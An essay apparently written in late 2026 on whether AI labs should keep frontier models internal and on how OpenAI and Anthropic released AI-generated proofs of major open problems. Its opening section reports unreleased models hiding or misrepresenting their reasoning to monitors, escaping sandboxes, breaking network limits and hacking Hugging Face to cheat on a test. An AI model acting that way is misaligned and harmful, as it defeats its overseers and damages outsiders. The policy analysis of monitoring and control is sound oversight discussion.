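### Keeping the strongest models internal

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported a dispute inside both companies. More than two dozen people told Mills that unreleased models were far more powerful than the products on sale and very difficult to control in tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for their human monitors. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were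 anonymous, and neither company had announced such a policy.

If a lab keeps a model for internal use, no customer can misuse it or train a copy on its answers, and the lab can switch it off without breaking anybody's product. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a compromise in which outsiders would use the model's abilities only through products for business, science or mathematics.

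A company might want the same thing for profit. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a narrow lead could earn more by using its best model to build products that rivals can't match than by selling access to it. Sam Altman of OpenAI rejected the idea, saying he wanted to put the technology in everyone's hands and that concentrated power over AI was "terrifying". Some models stay internal for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's "Model 2", for example, was one of many experimental versions it never meant to sell. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's staff used it heavily for coding and producing data.

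#### Why internal is not the same as safe

Anthropic's spokesperson replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The company added that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

The attack on Hugging Face in July is the best evidence that a model can harm outsiders before it has any customers. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted several of its models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. They escaped from a test environment through an unknown security flaw and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a hacking test. Because the models acted together, the case doesn't show what the unreleased one would have done alone.

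A milder warning came during testing of Mythos, when the model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The researcher found out when the model emailed him while he was in a park.

A lab can record everything its internal models do, but someone still has to review the records. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), a researcher who analysed the Hugging Face attack said that AI agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. If the monitored models also disguise their reasoning, the lab knows much less about its own systems than the table of access levels implies.

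Internal use therefore needs its own release decision, and the controls Shevlane describes for customers can also apply to staff and agents. A lab can start a new model on a few tasks, without internet access, and widen its permissions as the evidence improves. OpenAI has moved in this direction. After an internal research model broke through its network restrictions, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), the company's newer rules, published on 18 November, require that training environments for these models be cut off from the internet and call for risk assessments at several stages.

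#### What followed

Six days after Mills's report, Amodei (2026) announced several restrictions at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at recognising misuse, and moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It will also try out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic may use the model for safety work but not for research on making later models more capable.

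WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

He also proposed laws that would treat internal use much like a release. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), labs would have to assess risks before they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and the authorities could block either. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next generation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plans for controlling AI included no way to control the officials who would hold this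 power.

OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These limits would restrict what labs build, whereas most of Amodei's rules concern what labs do with a model and when.

Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic gave up much by pausing. The company had released its newest products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, three weeks earlier. It had already told investors about a training delay in October, and nobody outside had seen the original schedule. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to continue, and which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. Embedded evaluators could check the dates and the computer records, and publish what they find if their agreement allows it.

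## How labs released mathematical proofs by unreleased models in 2026

A lab can publish what a model produces without releasing the model. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic announced proofs of some of the hardest problems in mathematics, and nobody outside OpenAI could use the model that produced OpenAI's proofs. The releases went badly enough that thousands of mathematicians protested, even though mathematics should be the easiest subject in which to publish such results well. A proof is right or wrong whoever found it, and in principle a reader can check it without special equipment.

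OpenAI had done better in May, when one of its models disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper explaining the argument.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians wrote down their expectations before the biggest announcements began. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met at Leiden University in September 2025. A working group then drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

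The working group asked mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use, to search for the earlier work behind a result, and to take responsibility for correctness themselves. It wanted results to appear in peer-reviewed journals and books, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement. Companies that work with mathematicians should meet the same standards.

The group warned that companies were seeking publicity "on market timelines", before other mathematicians could judge the work. It also warned that translating between ordinary mathematics and computer code can introduce errors, a problem that appeared in OpenAI's most famous proof about four months later. But the group could not make companies act on these warnings, and it conceded that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions.

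### The race to solve Navier–Stokes

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is to determine whether the equations that describe how fluids move always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

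Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related questions, with some help from AI agents. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a line of research after learning about it from him and Alpöge.

OpenAI's write-up gives a different account, which Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes in his blog post *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026). The company says it heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, started work that day, and realised only later that one rumour concerned Alpöge. Sam Altman called them "rumors on the internet". Woit found none online from before 4 September, and according to another account they came from private conversations. Woit had also heard that news of the pair's progress reached OpenAI through Anthropic, possibly with some information about their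 methods, but he labelled this as rumour too.

A reader of Woit's blog quoted Buckmaster as saying he was told that OpenAI's model had received only the problem statement. If so, the prompt contained no hints, but the training data could still have contained some. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. Another reader complained that OpenAI had given a "non-denial denial" when asked whether its agents could have had data from the two researchers' own use of its models.

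Even by OpenAI's account, the company benefited from hearing that a solution was within reach, which is often the most useful thing to know about a hard problem. The more serious charge, that OpenAI used the pair's methods, is unproven. Dated prompts and a record of the training data could settle it, which the proof alone can't do.

Woit therefore proposed that anyone who publishes a proof found with AI agents should also explain exactly how they used the agents, as experimental scientists describe their equipment. One reader objected that nobody asks this of people, who may get their best idea while doing chores. But a company can keep a transcript of every prompt, and no such record exists of how a mathematician came up with an idea. Another reader pointed out that Alpöge had published earlier results found with Claude without releasing his prompts either.

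### What a Lean formalization proves

OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes proof as a paper and as a formalization in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. If the whole proof passes, the statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code, even if the person or AI model that wrote the proof is unreliable.

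Lean's kernel doesn't check whether definitions mean what their names suggest. For example, someone might claim a Lean proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is a famous open problem. If the code defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number qualifies, the proof only has to show that every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers. That is easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

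A proof can also rest on an extra, unproved assumption. This is easier to catch because Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof, which may be a thousand times longer. A successful check also doesn't show that anyone understands the argument or has credited the right people.

A Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of the Navier–Stokes proof, published on 6 October by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge. The team found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, so the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

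That may well be right, but if OpenAI can only call it possible, it probably didn't compare the two before publishing them. The mismatch matters most to people who want to learn from the proof. They will read the paper rather than the code, and could spend months on an argument that no computer has checked.

### An advisory group outside OpenAI's control

By 22 September nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which called on AI companies and mathematicians to address such problems urgently. OpenAI's response to the letter led to the creation of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), as Hairer (2026) explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. Its nine members include Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, who have all won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

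AGMAI says that OpenAI approached some of the group's members about an external advisory board, and that they decided, with the company's agreement, to create an independent group instead. Some newspapers reported that OpenAI formed the group. The members take no payment. According to Hairer, they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides legal and technical help.

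AGMAI is more independent than most outside evaluators of AI models, because it can write its recommendations without special access to a lab. It also has less power, and Hairer acknowledged that the labs could ignore its advice or use it for publicity. He joined partly because mathematicians who refused to say how the labs could do better would find it hard to complain afterwards. Another mathematician, Jerome Buzzi, replied that companies with any interest in academic standards could easily have hired people to help meet them.

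On 21 September, OpenAI's Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) announced that the new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but the company didn't say which. AGMAI's urgent first task was to advise OpenAI on what to do. It asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published its advice on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

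### The recommendations and the 722 manuscripts

AGMAI distinguished papers that a mathematician fully understands from papers that nobody understands yet. The first kind should follow the usual route of a preprint, a journal submission and talks to colleagues. For the second kind, the lab should do as much of the preparation as it can and then pay for the remaining human work.

On 6 October, OpenAI made its first large release after this advice, publishing 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families. Each family consists of a main result with its consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted AGMAI and drew on its recommendations.

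| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did with the 722 manuscripts | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on proprietary models | Said it would continue | No |
| Release as soon as possible | Published 15 days after claiming more than 100 results | Partly |
| A literature search, with credit for earlier ideas | Promised better citations in future releases | Partly at best |
| Papers in the usual mathematical style | Promised better exposition in future, and had people edit at least one paper | Partly at best |
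| A scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and said it was exploring alternatives | No |
| A record of every change | Keeps earlier versions public | Yes |
| The model's name and the prompts | Published neither | No |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | Gave one for 10 of the 372 families | Partly |
| Time taken and estimated cost | Published estimates of computing power | Mostly |
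| A Lean proof wherever possible | Provided many and promised more | Partly |
| The number of problems tried and how the lab chose them | Reported that it tried about 4,000 | At least the first half |
| Money for human study, distributed by existing non-profits | Promised to fund workshops and conferences | Promised, without the non-profits |
| The same access to results for everyone (added in late October) | Gave everyone the manuscripts at once | Yes |

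AGMAI also asked labs not to use mathematical results as marketing. It is hard to say whether OpenAI complied, because any proof by an unreleased model advertises the model.

#### Prompts

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports, citing *Scientific American*, that OpenAI didn't publish its prompts. The prompts would show how much help people gave the model, and other mathematicians could use a good one to try the same approach on their own problems. They would also have been short, since The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

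The missing prompt is the hardest omission to defend. A prompt that only states the problem reveals nothing about how OpenAI trained the model, and publishing it would support the company's claim that the model worked alone. If the prompt instead contains a clever strategy, it may have some commercial value, but the person who wrote it deserves some of the credit for the proof.

#### Failures and formal checks

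AGMAI wanted to know how many problems of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answered one of them, OpenAI got a result it considered worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. That is a high rate for open problems, especially with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing power, but readers couldn't work it out from the number of manuscripts alone.

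The share of manuscripts with a formal check matters just as much, because OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. Both the Free Press Journal and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* say only that "many" of the proofs had Lean versions, which could mean a third or nearly all. Given the Hansen study, readers also need to know how many of the Lean proofs match their papers.

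#### The request to stop

In its first request, AGMAI asked labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. University mathematicians can't compete with a secret model or learn to use it. This was the group's most radical request, and OpenAI clearly rejected it.

But OpenAI says it expanded these tests because its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. Published results on open problems are now among the few ways outsiders can judge an unreleased model's capabilities, and outsiders would lose this evidence if the labs complied. Labs could meet AGMAI's objection by releasing the model first, but a lab might have good safety reasons to wait. AGMAI seems to have expected labs to refuse, since the rest of its advice is for labs that carry on.

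### The Yang–Mills proof and its five physicists

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released each differently. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts have to turn into understanding. For two of the results, OpenAI asked outside experts to organise that work as "shepherds".

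OpenAI published the first result, a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about the behaviour of waves. According to OpenAI, the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. The company also published the second result, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slow some computations must be. It asked a group that included two of the scientists who proposed the hypothesis to explain the disproof. The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI gave the material only to a committee.

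OpenAI says it will seek no academic credit for these discoveries, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The shepherds get credit for what they write and must make sure that the results acknowledge the researchers whose ideas the models used. AGMAI had asked the labs to check these acknowledgments themselves before release.

The Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory has two parts. The first is to prove that the theory exists, meaning that its mathematics is sound. The second is to prove the "mass gap", meaning that the theory predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first. Its model had written a proof by 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Because the work was so long and complex, OpenAI waited until it finished the Lean version on 16 October. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026)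 quotes these dates from the company's announcement.

David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the five-member committee, which included Arthur Jaffe, who, with Witten, wrote the official description of the problem. In early November the members were checking that the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones, according to their second statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to fully understand.

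That had little effect. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) reports that within hours, other groups were publishing explanations that AI agents had written from the code. On 25 November the committee released everything it had.

#### What the delay caught

In their fourth statement, Douglas and colleagues defended checking before release. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. The members thought a short, fixed delay would be reasonable in such cases, but that the group applying a policy shouldn't also set it. They would therefore withhold nothing before physicists had openly discussed a policy.

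The weak theorem is the best evidence in any of these cases for delaying release, because Lean can't detect that kind of fault and it took experts to notice it. But OpenAI had already announced the result, so the delay prevented people from checking a claim that was in the newspapers. A reader's comment under Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) compared this to a repository that posts the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers but withholds the papers.

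OpenAI had claimed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles. Woit read the files and found that the construction has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives particles their mass. He called OpenAI's description fraudulent. Others might have noticed the problem earlier. Woit is a harsh critic who regards the whole affair as a publicity stunt, but other physicists can now check whether the Higgs field is missing.

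He also disputes that OpenAI solved half of the Millennium problem. The official description excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes certain properties of the theory, and he thinks OpenAI proved only weak existence. Mint reports that the committee disagrees and judges that the proof meets the first requirement. Witten called the work a "very important milestone". The disagreement is about what the problem requires, so Lean can't resolve it.

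### The Riemann hypothesis

On Friday 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262. The hypothesis implies that the error stays small in this way however far one counts.

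Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper. He had tried producing a written version for his own amusement and reached more than 250,000 pages, but he thought it would be inappropriate to post something so huge and unreadable. He hoped to simplify and explain the argument himself. He said he chose the general approach and Claude supplied the decisive step, and he included a timeline, compiled by Claude, that runs from 6 October to 16 November.

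The announcement didn't say which version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. It may well have been an unreleased model, since Anthropic had credited one in August with progress on the same problem.

Outsiders confirmed the proof much faster than the Yang–Mills proof. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check on his own computer and knew of at least three others who had done so. By 21 November, two organisations that support Lean were confident that the proof was correct, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent" confident, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math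 problem*, which cites *The New York Times*.

The proof fills about 175,000 files, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and Lean's main library already contained a definition of it. Yang–Mills theory had no such accepted definition, so the committee had to decide how the code should define it. How hard a formal proof is to check therefore depends much more on the statement being proved than on the proof's length.

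Alpöge announced the proof a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible", said that the cynical explanation was false, and mentioned "a constraint to respect" on when he could announce, which he didn't explain. He had asked Dario Amodei about announcing the proof late the previous Sunday, days before trading began. If the constraint was the share sale, the announcement was delayed a few days for a reason unrelated to mathematics.

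### Where each proof stood in late November

| Result | Formal check | Outside verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Yes, but the code doesn't match the paper | Hansen thinks the code contains a solution |
| The 722 manuscripts | Many, with more promised | None for the collection as a whole |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya | None reported | Open to anyone, with no reported verdict |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Yes | The expert group had reported no verdict |
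| Yang–Mills, existence | Yes | The committee accepts it, but Woit disputes that it solves half of the prize problem |
| Yang–Mills, mass gap | No proof claimed | Unsolved |
| Theories beyond pure Yang–Mills | Material released | Assessments incomplete |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Two Lean organisations and several mathematicians are confident |

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on the day of the announcement. Its rules require publication in a recognised outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so it can't award a prize for any of these proofs before late 2028.

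### Releasing proofs at once or in stages

Labs and their advisers gave several reasons for releasing proofs slowly. Some errors take an expert to find, as with the weak Yang–Mills theorem. Few people can referee any one of these papers, and releasing 722 at once could overwhelm them. Experts who get a proof early can also prepare a clear explanation, so that others don't have to work through an almost unreadable text.

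In late October AGMAI disagreed, calling for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills details and recommending that companies stop choosing people for early access, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. It gave three risks. Access is unequal, because the people a lab chooses get a head start on the next paper. Their reputation makes the claim look more solid before anyone else has seen it. The lab may also choose people who are friendly to it.

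Delay also wastes other people's time. For 15 days after 21 September, mathematicians knew that OpenAI claimed to have solved more than 100 open problems, but not which ones. A doctoral student could have spent those two weeks on a problem that was already solved. OpenAI could have published a list of titles on 21 September without overwhelming referees.

The fear of flooding the field with manuscripts justifies less delay than it seems to. Nobody has to read a manuscript just because it is online, and releasing papers later doesn't shorten the queue for referees. The committee's final policy, to publish everything immediately and mark it as unassessed, keeps most of the benefit of checking papers first without the secrecy. If a lab does want experts to look first, it should also delay the announcement, for a few weeks at most, so that the public can examine the evidence on the day it hears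 of the claim.

All these reasons concern correctness, credit and understanding. Neither OpenAI nor the committee said that it held back a proof because someone might use it to do harm. OpenAI came closest in its statement of 21 September, when it said that the responsible deployment of such abilities matters beyond mathematics, but that concerns who may use the model. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have been the natural candidate for a review of possible harms, since encryption relies on some computations being too slow to finish, but OpenAI published the disproof on the day it announced it.
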